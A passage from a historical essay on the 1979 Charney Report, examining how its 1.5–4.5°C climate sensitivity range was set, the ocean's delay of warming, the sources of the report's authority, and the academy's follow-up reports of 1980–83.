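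The group gave no separate reason for choosing 3°C. It is halfway between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, close to the 3.1°C average of the five runs, and equal to the warming in the only published run. But the simple calculation gave only 2.4°C. To get 3°C from that formula, λ has to be about 1.3, not 1.7, so something beyond water vapour and the likely amount of melting has to contribute. The group did not identify what that was. It did compare its range with the simple calculation's range of 1.6°C to 4.5°C, which was almost the same.

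### Another account of the same numbers

Richard Kerr's "Three Degrees of Consensus" (*Science*, 2004) gives a shorter account of how the range came about. Kerr wrote that Manabe told the group on the first day that his model warmed by 2°C, and that Hansen reported a recent result of 4°C the next day. According to Manabe, Charney thought half a degree was a reasonable margin of error, so he subtracted it from the lower number and added it to the higher one. Kerr was reporting on a 2004 workshop in Paris, where more than one researcher dismissed the range and its best estimate as hand waving.

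Manabe's version has become the popular one. Gavin (2006) wrote in *Climate sensitivity*, on the website RealClimate, that Charney averaged 2°C and 4°C and added half a degree for error at each end of the range. AIP calls the range a rough-and-ready compromise that the panel argued out among themselves. Hansen, who joined the meeting by telephone while running a summer institute, also recalls the two results as 2°C and about 4°C.

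The report and Manabe's account give the same limits, 1.5°C and 4.5°C, but differ in how the upper one was calculated. In both, the lower limit is 2 minus 0.5. The upper limit is 3.5 plus 1 in the report and 4 plus 0.5 in Manabe's account. The 4°C is presumably H2, at 3.9°C, which the group set aside in the report for the more realistic H1. The group lowered the upper estimate from 4 to 3.5°C and raised the margin from 0.5 to 1°C, so the upper limit stayed where Charney had put it.

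It is therefore quite possible that Charney settled the range during the week and that the group worked out the detailed justification later, while its members were still consulting one another. However, Manabe was speaking some 25 years later, and he was a guest, not one of the group's nine members, so he may not have known what else the group considered. The arguments about convection and ice are equally good reasons for thinking that the truth lay between the two models, whether the group thought of them before or after Charney chose the range. But the report does not show why the upper margin should be 1°C rather than 0.7°C or 2°C, and on this point Manabe's simpler story may be close to the truth.

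### What "probable error" meant

The summary gives the estimate as 3°C "with a probable error of ±1.5°C". Probable error is an old statistical term for the distance on either side of the best estimate within which the true value has an even chance of lying. On that definition, the group gave a one-in-two chance that the warming would be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C.

The summary gives a "probable error" of 1.5°C, which strictly means a 50 per cent chance that the true value lies within the range. In the chapter on the models, the group gave no probability and wrote that it believed the warming "will be in the range 1.5°C to 4.5°C", which suggests near certainty. According to Hansen, Charney later explained that he had meant at least a 50 per cent chance that the warming would fall within the range.

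The words "at least" matter, because a strict reading of "probable error" does not fit the rest of the report. If the errors followed a bell curve, a probable error of 1.5°C would imply about a 9 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would not warm the Earth, and the same chance of more than 6°C of warming. But the group wrote that it had looked for any physical effect that could make the warming negligible and had found none, so it cannot have believed that the chance of no warming was that high. More likely, it used the term loosely for a rough margin, or thought the possible errors on the low side were much smaller than a bell curve allows.

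The probability attached to the range matters a great deal for policy. If the range has a 50 per cent chance of containing the true value and the misses divide equally, there is a one-in-four chance of more than 4.5°C. Warming above 4.5°C might well be more likely than warming below 1.5°C, because dividing by a small λ stretches the high side. If the range nearly always contains the true value, warming above 4.5°C is a remote possibility. Later assessments used the same range with other probabilities, so any comparison has to account for the probability each one attached to it.

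### How independent were the two sets of models?

The five runs came from only two groups, and each group reused much of its own model from one run to the next, so they provided less evidence than five independent models would have. Charney and colleagues stressed that the two laboratories had built their models independently, with different grids, treatments of snow and rules for cloud. This independence was a strength because an error in one team's programming or convection rule would probably not appear in the same form in the other's work. Both teams still found a warming of at least 2°C.

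But independent teams can leave out the same things. Neither model included the heat carried by ocean currents, which may be as much as half of the heat moving towards the poles at some latitudes. The group thought this omission would mainly affect where the warming occurred, not its global average. Clouds were a more serious problem, because both teams represented them crudely and adjusted their rules to match the present climate. The group pointed out that a rule that gives the right clouds today could still give the wrong change in clouds when carbon dioxide doubles. If both models had missed a way in which clouds cool a warming planet, both would have overestimated the warming, even if their results agreed.

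The group's check against simple models was also less independent than it appears. *Manabe’s Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* (Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy, 2022) recounts how Manabe made the first credible estimates of climate sensitivity in the 1960s with a model of a single column of air, and identifies the assumption of fixed relative humidity as one of the crucial ingredients. The column models from which Charney's group took its λ of 2.0 made the same assumption, so Manabe's large model was checked partly against an idea he had introduced. The large models did test that idea to some extent, because they calculated how much water the air held instead of assuming fixed relative humidity, and relative humidity came out roughly constant.

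Simple models also helped explain why the warming occurred. In their 2011 retrospective, *Perspectives on a Scientific Assessment*, Bony, Stevens, Held and colleagues credit much of the group's insight to its emphasis on physical understanding, gained from theory and simple models. The part of the warming due to carbon dioxide, water vapour and melting ice can be worked out step by step, so a critic would have to say which step was wrong.

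Hansen's later analysis of his own model, which took three years, found that water vapour, snow and ice together raised its warming from 1.2°C to 2.4°C, the same as the likely value in Charney's simple calculation. In Manabe's global model they raised it to 2.0°C. The rest of the warming in Hansen's model, up to about 4°C, came from clouds, which decreased slightly as the planet warmed and let in more sunlight. So the two models nearly agreed about the feedbacks that the group could check by hand, and the large difference between them came from clouds, which the group could not check that way. In 1979 the group had attributed part of that difference to snow, ice and convection. It was right to give clouds the larger margin of error, but neither model was good evidence of how large the margin should be.

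The group found the results "basically consistent and mutually supporting", but added that nobody could be sure that some overlooked effect would not invalidate them. Two models with similar averages could produce quite different monsoons and rainfall, so the group did not consider them at all reliable about changes in particular regions, which farmers and governments would most need to know about.

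### Why the ocean would delay the warming

A planet with doubled carbon dioxide does not warm by 3°C at once, because the sea takes time to warm. Modellers usually assumed that only the top 70 metres or so of the sea, which wind and waves keep well mixed, affected the delay. On that assumption, the surface would come close to its final temperature within about a decade.

The oceanographers in the group doubted this. Winds over the subtropical gyres, the slow circular currents that fill much of each ocean basin, push surface water together and force it down. The group estimated that this water sinks 10 to 20 centimetres a day, or about 35 to 75 metres a year, over more than half the area of the ocean. This would carry heat into the intermediate waters beneath the mixed layer within several decades. Radioactive material from nuclear weapons tests had already reached those waters, evidence that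 surface water did move down. Including the intermediate waters made the ocean's capacity to absorb heat on this timescale nearly ten times that of the mixed layer alone, and the group concluded that the full warming might arrive several decades later than the usual assumption implied.

Sea covers 70 per cent of the Earth, and warming a layer of it 70 metres deep by 1°C takes roughly 200 million joules for each square metre of the planet's surface. Dividing that by λ gives the approximate time the planet takes to complete nearly two-thirds of its warming. With λ at 1.3, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 3°C, this is about five years. If ten times as much water has to warm, it is about fifty.

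By the same calculation, a smaller λ means both more warming and a longer delay, which the group did not discuss. With a sensitivity of 1.5°C the fifty years become about 25, and with 4.5°C they become more than 70. Hansen writes that researchers recognised this within a few years, and that the delay depends strongly on climate sensitivity and amounts to centuries, not decades. This dependence also makes early temperature records hard to interpret, because a planet that has warmed only a little may have a low sensitivity, or it may have a high one and still be far from balance.

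The delay made it risky to wait for proof. Suomi wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." At any given date the world would have warmed by less than the eventual amount, so people would see little change while carbon dioxide accumulated. The group warned that there might be no sign until the air already held enough carbon dioxide to make appreciable climate change inevitable.

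The moving water would carry carbon down as well as heat, so the share of emissions that stayed in the air might be 40 per cent or a little less, rather than the usual estimate of 50 per cent. Carbon dioxide would then take longer to double. But the sea absorbs a smaller share as the concentration rises, and the group expected the atmosphere to need centuries to recover.

Later work changed what the delay means for a world that stops emitting. Charney's group considered a planet where carbon dioxide doubles and then stays at that level, so warming continues as the ocean catches up. To hold the level steady, however, people would have to keep emitting enough to replace what the sea and the forests absorb. If net emissions fell to zero, the level would begin to decline. AIP reports that in models that track carbon year by year, whose results researchers explained around 2013, the global temperature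 then stabilises almost at once. The warming that Charney's group described as merely postponed is therefore unavoidable only while carbon dioxide stays high.

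## Where did the report's authority come from?

Charney's group contributed its judgement of other people's results. It chose which model runs to count, explained why the two laboratories disagreed and estimated how far wrong both might be. It also put on record four runs that had not appeared in a journal.

People might have trusted that judgement because of who the members were, how independent they were of the modellers, how narrow their question was, who had asked it, whose name was on the cover, or because separate studies agreed. Two reports from the previous two years had only some of these advantages.

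| | Revelle's academy panel, 1977 | JASON, 1979 | Charney's group, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy's name | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mostly climate specialists | Mixed | No | Yes |
| Question | Energy, climate, the effects on people and the remedies | Carbon dioxide levels, warming and some effects | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
| Source of the warming estimate | One published model | Its own models | Five runs from two laboratories |
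| Estimate for a doubling | 2–3°C in middle latitudes | 2–3°C | 3°C ± 1.5°C |

The Charney Report may have become the standard reference because only Charney's group combined specialists, a single question and a comparison of models that other people had built. The three estimates are too close together for the number to explain it, and the academy's name alone cannot, because Revelle's panel had it too. But three cases cannot settle the matter, especially as the 1979 reports also benefited from the argument over synthetic fuel.

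### The members and their distance from the models

The members had considerable standing. Charney had led the team that made the first computer weather forecast, in 1950. Henry Stommel had explained why the Gulf Stream runs along the western side of the Atlantic, and Richard Goody had written a standard textbook on atmospheric radiation, the subject on which JASON had gone wrong. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, mainstream climate scientists were unconvinced by JASON's "little physics project" and regarded climate as their own territory. They could not dismiss Charney's group that way. But Nierenberg and colleagues add that many climate scientists were also uneasy about the Charney report because they thought the models were incomplete.

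Neither Manabe nor Hansen was a member of the group, so nobody in it had to defend a temperature he had calculated himself. Suomi's foreword also emphasised the group's distance from the Climate Research Board. The board's membership, listed at the front of the report, suggests why this mattered. Joseph Smagorinsky directed the Princeton laboratory that had produced three of the five runs, William Nierenberg was a co-author of the JASON study, and Roger Revelle had chaired the 1977 panel. If the board had done the work, all three would have been judging research they had written or supervised.

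At least seven of the nine members came from outside the board, though Charney and Cecil Leith belonged to it. Some of the outsiders were nonetheless close to the subject. Akio Arakawa had helped to build the UCLA model from which Hansen's descended, and Smagorinsky had worked in Charney's forecasting team in the 1950s. The newsletter that praised the experts for having had little to do with carbon dioxide was therefore wrong about several of them.

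This closeness helped the review, because finding the faults in the two laboratories' rules for convection required knowing how such rules work. JASON's physicists had more distance and got the heating wrong. The group criticised both laboratories, despite the risk that reviewers would go easy on colleagues. It is harder to rule out that members and modellers shared a blind spot, particularly about clouds.

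### One question

The narrow question helped the members agree, because meteorologists did not have to settle how much coal the world would burn. It also suited Press, who made the request, and Handler, who received it. *Raising the Alarm* (Henderson 2014), a dissertation on how American scientists argued about environmental threats, places both men in a group of elite scientists who believed in "organized skepticism", meaning that scientists should test a claim among themselves before releasing it to the public. The group thought that researchers who used their credentials to campaign for policies endangered the authority of science, and they were even more critical of "prophets of doom".

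A report that told Carter to abandon synthetic fuel would probably have struck both men as advocacy. Press's complaint to the Council on Environmental Quality in April 1980, about six months after the Charney report reached the academy's board, supports this. He told the council that its draft on carbon dioxide would raise public alarm about hazards that were "so speculative and uncertain", even though he had requested the academy's assessment himself and it had found no reason to expect negligible warming.

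His complaint is consistent with that finding, because Charney's group had written that nobody could yet adequately project the regional changes that would determine the social consequences. Leaving out the hazards protected the group's estimate from the charge of alarmism, but it also allowed officials to accept 3°C of warming and still treat the damage as guesswork.

The group kept to the physics. Suomi, the board's chairman, went a little further in the foreword, where he warned about a wait-and-see policy. Some readers have taken this as a call to action, though Nierenberg and colleagues point out that it falls far short of proposing any policy.

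### The request and the academy's procedures

The group was answering a question from the White House. The board also had regular contacts in ten federal departments and agencies and with the staff of committees in both houses of Congress, so it could easily get the answer to officials. Even so, OSTP asked for its follow-up study before it had examined this one. The office chiefly wanted to know when the problem would arrive, a question the group had answered only roughly.

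The academy's name carries weight because it is supposed to mean that a report followed a set procedure. According to the notice at the front of the Charney report, the academy chose the members for their competence and "with regard for appropriate balance". A separate group then reviewed the draft under rules approved by a committee drawn from the academies of science and engineering and the Institute of Medicine. The notice does not name the reviewers.

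Writing, reviewing and sending out the report took less than twelve weeks. The meeting ended on 27 July 1979, and on 18 October the Climate Research Board was already discussing the report's reception. The printed passage on clouds gave 0.3 watts per square metre where the group meant 0.9, an error that would have turned the cooling effect of more cloud into a warming. The academy added a correction slip. Either the reviewers missed the error or a printer introduced it later, so the review did not guarantee that the printed text was correct.

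The board's own complaint about "hurried and irregular procedures" was more serious. The board demanded that future work be more orderly, with fuller participation by its members and other parts of the NRC.

Nierenberg and colleagues quote this from a draft record of the meeting, found among William Nierenberg's papers. He was a member of the board, the study had just corrected a report he had helped to write, and two of the three historians are his children. These connections don't make the quotation doubtful, but they are a reason not to treat its wording as a neutral verdict. In the passages they quote, the board objected to how the academy had set up the study and who had taken part, but it did not dispute the 3°C estimate and appreciated how much the group had done in so short a time.

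The board also objected that readers took the study for the board's own position, and the report's presentation helps explain why. The title page describes a report to the board by an ad hoc group, but the report lists the nineteen board members and their government contacts before the nine authors. The board's chairman wrote the foreword, and readers had to order copies from the board. Climate Files, an online archive of climate documents, still lists the study under the board's name.

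The board responsible for the Charney Report liked the study's process less than any other part of it. If careful procedure were the main source of an assessment's authority, the report should therefore have had less than most academy reports. Yet according to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science* (2025), people still celebrate it as the first assessment of what was known about climate change, a description that overlooks Revelle's reports of 1965 and 1977. The same article attributes the careful wording of a 2001 climate report to the academies' rigorous process. Few people outside the academy could have known how the board viewed the 1979 process, so readers may have trusted a procedure that they assumed the academy had followed as usual.

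### The agreement of separate studies

In its press release the academy stressed that independent studies agreed. The group had made a similar argument in the report, where it based its confidence on simple models whose results could be "understood in purely physical terms" and on large simulations that confirmed them. Much of the press treated the report as an audit that had failed to find an error. *Science* summarised it on 23 November 1979 under the headline "CO2 in Climate: Gloomsday Predictions Have No Fault", which All Our Yesterdays reproduces.

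The World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago, so why didn't we act* (2019) likewise praises the members for sceptically looking for anything that might invalidate their conclusions. Failing to find errors is good evidence if the people looking are able and look hard. The members were able, but they had only five days together and some weeks of further consultation.

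The agreement was real, but it was much better evidence that the warming would not be negligible than for any particular size of warming. Anyone who concluded from the press release that independent studies had confirmed 3°C would have claimed more than the group did.

Part of the report's authority today comes from the fact that the world warmed after 1979 much as Charney and his colleagues had expected. The World Economic Forum article relies on this. The later warming is good evidence of their judgement, but it cannot explain why anyone believed them in 1979.

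### Four theories of expert authority

*Science on Stage* (Hilgartner, 2000), one of several attempts to explain how advisory bodies become credible, compares expert advice to theatre. Hilgartner argues that these bodies control what the audience sees and keep drafts, quarrels and doubts backstage. His evidence comes from three academy reports on diet and health, which he summarised in Times Higher Education's *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*. One was a proposed revision of the recommended daily allowances for nutrients, which the academy declined to publish in 1985 because the committee and its reviewers could not agree. Frank Press, by then the academy's president, announced the decision.

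On this theory, the Charney report's authority should have depended on people not seeing how it was produced. The record partly fits. The board's complaint stayed in its files, and Manabe's story of how Charney set the range became widely known only decades later. But the group also disclosed much that, on this theory, it should have hidden, including how little of its evidence had been published and how much of its range was guesswork. Hilgartner could reply that candour is itself an effective performance, but then both secrecy and openness would confirm the theory.

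A later lawsuit, covered in Benowitz's *Suit Puts Focus On Advisory Panel Consensus-Building*, threatened to open the academy's committee proceedings to outsiders. Congress settled the matter in 1997 with special rules that require the academy to announce its committee members, gather information in open meetings and name its reviewers, but still let it deliberate in private. *Improving Scientific Advice to Government*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that reforms intended to increase transparency and reduce bias may be weakening such panels. The Charney group worked before these rules, and nobody can now check from public minutes whether its members disagreed.

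Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990) studies the scientists who advise American regulators. Jasanoff found that advisers gain authority by drawing a line between science and policy, and that they have to negotiate where the line goes. Successful advisers produce what she calls serviceable truth, knowledge that is sound enough by scientific standards and good enough to act on. Charney's preface fits this account well. The group declared itself incompetent to predict human society, which strengthened its claim to speak about the atmosphere. But the group could have drawn the line elsewhere, as Revelle's panel had.

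Jasanoff's cases also suggest a limit to the comparison. Regulators' advisers face companies that will go to court to challenge a study. In 1979 no regulation depended on climate sensitivity, so nobody had much reason to attack the estimate, and its authority was largely untested.

*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash and colleagues, 2003) argues that information influences decisions when its users find it credible, salient and legitimate. Credible information meets scientific standards, salient information answers its users' questions, and legitimate information comes from a process that people regard as fair to different interests and views. Improving one of these qualities can damage another. The Charney report was strong on credibility. Its salience was mixed, because it responded to a White House request but did not answer OSTP's question about timing.

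The Charney Report was weakest on legitimacy. Eight of the nine members worked at American institutions, and nobody represented farmers, the coal industry or the countries that warming might harm most. The theory would predict resistance from people left out, and the first resistance came from inside the academy, when the board asked for fuller participation. Including more outsiders might have made the result acceptable to more people, but it would have made the report much harder to finish in a summer.

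*Discerning Experts* (2019), by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes, Dale Jamieson and colleagues, examines assessments of acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. It concludes that assessors create knowledge as well as summarise it, and that their wish to speak with one voice can lead them to leave out what they cannot agree on, including serious dangers. The Charney panel clearly created knowledge in 1979, since no model had produced its range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, which became the most cited result in the report.

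The second point fits the estimate less well. If a wish for harmony had made the group cautious, it might have kept to the models' results. Instead it widened their range at both ends, and by more at the hot end. Caution shows more in the choice of question, which excluded sea-level rise and harm to farming.

### When agreement is evidence

All four theories explain why people believe experts. Philosophers have also asked whether people should believe them, particularly when the experts agree. Ten experts may reach the same answer because the evidence points to it, or because they trained together, deferred to a senior colleague or wanted to finish the meeting.

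Boaz Miller's *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) proposes three conditions under which shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus. The experts must mean the same thing by what they agree on, their agreement must appear to rest on several lines of evidence, and it must extend across people of different backgrounds and interests. The Charney group meets the first condition for its main question, because everyone was estimating the settled climate after a doubling of carbon dioxide. It partly meets the second, since the simple and large models were different kinds of evidence but shared some assumptions. It hardly meets the third, since all nine members were men and either atmospheric scientists or oceanographers. By Miller's test, the agreement that warming would be appreciable is better evidence than the agreement on 3°C, which rested on fewer and less varied results.

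John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) describes an academy panel of geneticists in the 1950s that had to recommend a limit on the public's exposure to radiation. The members disagreed widely about how much harm a given dose would do, but presented a united position, partly to protect their credibility. A joint statement of this kind may be poor evidence of what each member believed.

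There is no sign that Charney's group hid a dispute of this sort, though no minutes exist that could rule it out. The vague phrase "probable error" could have hidden a disagreement without anyone intending it. A member who thought the range had an even chance of being right and a member who was nearly certain of it could both have accepted the same sentence. They would have agreed on the numbers but not on how much to trust them, and how much to trust them was half of what Press had asked about.

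The members published their steps, so a physicist who distrusted all nine of them could still check the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, the effect of water vapour and the reasons for preferring one simulation to another. On those points, the group's consensus adds little. But the choice of 3°C and the extra degree at the top of the range were judgements, and for those a reader has only the members' word.

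Most readers, including most presidents, cannot check the physics. In the National Academy of Sciences' *The Science of Science Communication II* (2014), the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson describes a model in which the public can be confident of what the expert community certifies, provided it understands how the experts know. She concedes that the model is not completely accurate. For example, Andrew Wakefield's 1998 article linking vaccination to a developmental disorder in children passed peer review, and experts had to correct the mistake afterwards. By Jamieson's standard, a layperson in 1979 had good reason to trust the Charney group's conclusion that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world appreciably, because results from two laboratories and a short calculation all supported it. The same person had much less basis for judging how likely 5°C of warming was.

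## Did the academy's next reports strengthen the finding or soften it?

Between 1980 and 1983 three academy committees took up carbon dioxide again. They kept Charney's range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C and warned that other gases could add about as much warming as carbon dioxide. On most other points they were more reassuring than the warnings of 1979. They expected carbon dioxide to double later, thought the damage would be smaller in the next few decades, and advised the government to pay for research before changing its energy policy. Historians have disputed whether the calmer view in the last and longest report, the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983), was that of the whole committee or only its chairman.

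| | Schelling's panel, 1980 | Smagorinsky's panel, 1982 | Nierenberg's committee, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Economic and social effects of more carbon dioxide | Does the Charney estimate still hold? | Everything from future fuel use to the effects on society |
| Members | An economist as chairman, with Revelle, Woodwell, Smagorinsky and Nierenberg | Nine climate scientists and oceanographers | Five physical scientists, two economists, an ecologist and an agricultural scientist |
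| Climate sensitivity | Not its subject | 3°C ± 1.5°C, no substantial change | Same range, with the lower part more likely |
| Advice | Learn more before deciding | More research and regular reassessment | More research, no change in energy policy yet |

### Schelling's letter

Charney's group had left the social consequences of warming to others, and within months the academy received two letters about them, both quoted by Nierenberg and colleagues. On 30 October 1979 Senator Abraham Ribicoff wrote to Philip Handler, the academy's president, about a synthetic fuels bill that would require a study of the economic, physical and social effects of climate change. On 2 January 1980 Frank Press asked Handler whether the academy was interested in the economic and political side of the problem. The Climate Research Board gave the job to Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, and a small panel.

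The panel replied by letter in the spring. Its members expected carbon dioxide to pose "exceedingly difficult and divisive policy questions" for every country and admitted they did not know enough to answer most of them. But they wrote, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

Whether that is true depends on what counts as the problem. If it is the warming people can feel, the ocean's slow response helps the panel's case, because it gives researchers extra decades to work. If it is the carbon dioxide already in the air, the same delay makes waiting more dangerous, as Verner Suomi had warned in 1979. The research also had to finish early enough for governments to act on it. A government that learned in 2010 that it should stop burning coal would still need decades to replace its power stations.

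Schelling returned to the subject much later in *Climate Change*, an essay on what uncertainty implies about waiting. He wrote that the uncertainty about how much a given increase in carbon dioxide would warm the world had stayed about as wide for a quarter of a century.

That same spring, Press wrote to the Council on Environmental Quality to complain about its draft report. He objected partly to the timing, because the country was in "great national trauma with respect to energy, inflation, and foreign affairs". The council revised the draft and did not publish it until January 1981, seven months after Congress passed the energy law that the report might have influenced. Press's letter may have contributed to the delay, but the published correspondence does not establish that it did.

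### The study that Congress ordered

That law was the Energy Security Act of June 1980. It set up a corporation to encourage the production of two million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992. It also told the academy, through OSTP, to study how much carbon dioxide this programme and all other burning of fossil fuel would add to the air, and what the economic, physical, climatic and social effects would be. The academy had three years, so its findings would come too late to affect the decision to authorise the fuel.

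The CO2 Newsletter welcomed the study anyway. Its editorial complained that the many controversies over carbon dioxide were paralysing political action, and hoped that Congress had at last found qualified arbiters.

In September 1980 the Climate Research Board created the Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee and made William Nierenberg its chairman. Nierenberg, a physicist, had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project and had directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography since 1965. The board had complained about how the academy organised the Charney study, and this time it took charge of designing and managing the work.

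The committee's first difficulty was money. OSTP provided an initial $250,000, but the Carter administration left office without authorising the rest. The committee met three times in the autumn of 1980 and then suspended most of its work. Nierenberg and the committee's executive secretary, John Perry, spent the first half of 1981 lobbying for funds. OSTP, by then under Ronald Reagan, approved them on 26 June with support from Congress and the Department of Energy.

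### Checking the 3°C

One project continued without the main grant. The committee wanted an update of the estimate by Charney and colleagues, and Joseph Smagorinsky's panel met three times between March and July 1981 to produce it.

This panel was less independent of the models than Charney's had been. Its members included Syukuro Manabe and James Hansen, who had not been in the 1979 group, as well as Smagorinsky and the ocean modeller Kirk Bryan, who worked at the same Princeton laboratory as Manabe. Four of the nine members came from the two laboratories whose simulations Charney's group had relied on. Smagorinsky also chaired the academy committee that had set up the panel. However, a wider group reviewed the draft. According to Smagorinsky's preface, it included members of Charney's original group, other experts, the parent committees and the academy's own review committee.

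The panel found no new results that called for a substantial revision of 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C. In his 1983 chapter for the National Research Council, Smagorinsky cautioned that the range was the best judgement of two panels, based on a small number of simulations that were not independent, because all the modellers had made similar physical assumptions. Two newer simulations, one by the National Center for Atmospheric Research and one by Hansen's team, also fell within the range or close to it, but they added only a little support because they shared many of the same assumptions.

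The panel had to deal with two recent studies with far lower estimates of the warming. In one, S. B. Idso measured how air temperature varied with the radiation the ground absorbed and used the relationship to estimate the effect of more carbon dioxide. The panel objected that carbon dioxide heats the whole lower atmosphere as well as the ground. The air and the surface constantly exchange heat and moisture, so the surface warms in response to the total extra energy in both. Counting only the extra radiation reaching the ground can therefore greatly underestimate the final warming. Short-term local measurements can also underestimate it, because winds carry heat away and the sea stores it before the temperature has fully responded.

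This answer was good because it identified the step at which the low estimates went wrong. Smagorinsky let the researchers from both studies review the panel's draft, and he recorded in the preface that they "remain unconvinced". His panel had examined the work of people who thought they had found what Charney's group had looked for, a physical effect that could make the warming negligible.

The 1982 panel also gave firmer figures for how long the ocean would delay the climate's response. The response would take two or three years if the atmosphere exchanged heat only with the wind-stirred surface layer, and 20 to 30 years if it exchanged heat with the upper 500 metres. Deeper water would absorb some heat, but measurements of substances carried down from the surface suggested that it mixed too slowly to dominate within a century. The panel was as uncertain about clouds as Charney's group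 had been and thought it premature to draw conclusions about them.

Other gases made the problem larger. Methane, nitrous oxide, ozone and the chlorofluorocarbons, industrial gases used in aerosol cans, also absorb infrared radiation. In the 1983 report Lester Machta, a government atmospheric scientist, collected estimates of what each might do:

- Doubling nitrous oxide would warm the surface by 0.3–0.4°C, and doubling methane by 0.3°C.
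- Doubling the ozone in the lower atmosphere would add 0.9°C.
- Each of the two commonest chlorofluorocarbons would add about 0.15°C if it rose from nothing to one part per billion.

No other gas came near the effect of carbon dioxide on its own, but the others together could match it. Smagorinsky concluded that, if they did, the equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide would arrive much sooner than the doubling itself.

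### *Changing Climate*

Nierenberg's committee published its nearly 500-page report in October 1983. Nierenberg explained in the preface that nobody could be an expert on the entire problem, so the committee had given each topic to specialists, who signed their own chapters. The committee as a whole endorsed only the 90-page synthesis at the front.

Most of the specialists expected the danger to arrive later than earlier forecasts had. Those forecasts, including JASON's date of about 2035 for a doubling of carbon dioxide, had extrapolated a growth rate for fuel use. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, instead ran a model with many combinations of low, medium and high values for population growth, economic growth, the ease of replacing fossil fuels and other factors. This let him and Gary Yohe attach probabilities to the results. In their average case, carbon dioxide reached 600 parts per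 million, a nominal doubling, around 2070. They could also estimate how heavily a government would have to tax carbon to change the outcome.

Revelle expected the sea to rise about 70 centimetres over the next hundred years, compared with 144 to 217 centimetres in earlier studies. He had held a workshop on the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose possible collapse had worried Gordon MacDonald in 1979. The experts there concluded that the sheet was highly unlikely to disappear within 200 years, even with the fastest conceivable ice movement. Revelle still thought a much faster rise quite possible in later centuries. Paul Waggoner, who ran an agricultural research station in Connecticut, foresaw no harm to American farming except perhaps a shortage of water for irrigation.

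George Woodwell, the committee's ecologist and one of the strongest critics of the synthetic fuels programme, also indirectly supported a later date. He believed that cutting down forests released between 1.8 and 4.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Machta and the geochemist Peter Brewer thought this was too high, because measurements of the air and sea could not account for so much carbon, and the report used a figure of about 2 billion. But if Woodwell was right, a smaller share of total emissions was staying in the air, so carbon dioxide would rise more slowly for any given use of fuel.

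The committee also leaned towards the lower part of Charney's range, because of work by a group under Gunter Weller that had looked for signs of warming in past temperatures. The group's argument depended on how much carbon dioxide the air had held before industry. Each equal percentage increase in carbon dioxide adds about the same heating. If the original level was 300 parts per million, the rise to 334 by 1979 added about 15 per cent of the heating from a doubling. If it was 265, the lowest figure that Machta thought likely, the rise added about a third, and the same observed warming would imply a sensitivity only about half as large. Weller's group concluded that with an original level well below 300, sensitivity had to be under about 3°C.

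The calculation was reasonable, but it relied on assumptions that the committee could not check. Weller's group stated one of them, that nothing else had raised or lowered the temperature. Smagorinsky's panel had been unable to tell whether particles from human activity would warm the planet or cool it. If they cooled it, the true sensitivity would be higher than the record suggested. The inference also depended on how much the ocean had delayed the warming, and Weller's group did not believe that the temperature record yet confirmed any warming due to carbon dioxide. The record could be evidence against very high sensitivities, but it did little to show where in the range the true value lay.

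Schelling wrote the chapter on society alone, and it largely repeated the conclusions of his 1980 panel. He stressed that the world might have quite different problems in fifty or a hundred years, and he compared the expected change in climate with the changes people accept when they migrate. Smagorinsky borrowed the comparison in his own chapter, writing that the warming would be greater globally than any natural change civilisation had lived through, though far smaller than the changes people had chosen by moving. Both statements can be true, but the comparison with migration is weaker than it looks. Migrants choose their new climate and usually move to places where farms and buildings already suit it, while a farmer whose summers become drier has not chosen the change and may have the wrong crops.

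The committee recommended a larger research programme that included alternative fuels, and suggested that limiting the other greenhouse gases might be an easier place to start than limiting carbon dioxide. It proposed no near-term change in fossil fuel use. Nierenberg summed up the attitude as "concern, but not panic", which was close to what Press had recommended to Carter in 1977. But the members wrote in the executive summary that they were deeply concerned, and that "we may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined."

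### The dispute over William Nierenberg

In *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that by 1980 scientists were approaching agreement that governments should limit carbon dioxide, and that William Nierenberg turned the 1983 report against that view. They wrote that he believed people would adapt to whatever climate they got. As chairman, they argued, he used the chapters by the economists Schelling and Nordhaus to present warming as a distant problem that people could adapt to, and played down the physical scientists' worries. They connected this with his conservative politics and his work for Reagan's transition team.

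Nierenberg and colleagues, two of whom are the chairman's children, replied in the same journal in 2010. They used the minutes and letters in his papers at Scripps, which are evidence against the charge on several points.

The board asked Nierenberg to lead its work on carbon dioxide in October 1979, a year before Reagan's election, so Reagan's transition team cannot have been behind his selection. Economists joined the committee because Congress had asked about economic effects and Schelling had just chaired a study of them. The preference for a lower sensitivity came from Weller's group, though Oreskes and her co-authors thought Nierenberg had inserted it without evidence. The minutes of an early meeting show that Nierenberg called a theory of ocean circulation speculative and said that most oceanographers disagreed with it, but Oreskes and her co-authors described him as promoting the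 theory against the opinion of the others.

Perry recalled in 2007 that Jesse Ausubel, a staff member who also worked on Nordhaus's model, had written the synthesis with some guidance and editing from Nierenberg. The committee members went over it together at a two-day meeting in March 1983. Sixteen outside experts and the parent board's members then had a chance to review the report, and all but two of the outside reviewers thought it generally well balanced. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg complained that it gave the impression of "let's cool it" and wanted a prominent statement in favour of nuclear power. The other dissenter wanted the committee to do more to calm what they considered extreme visions of the future.

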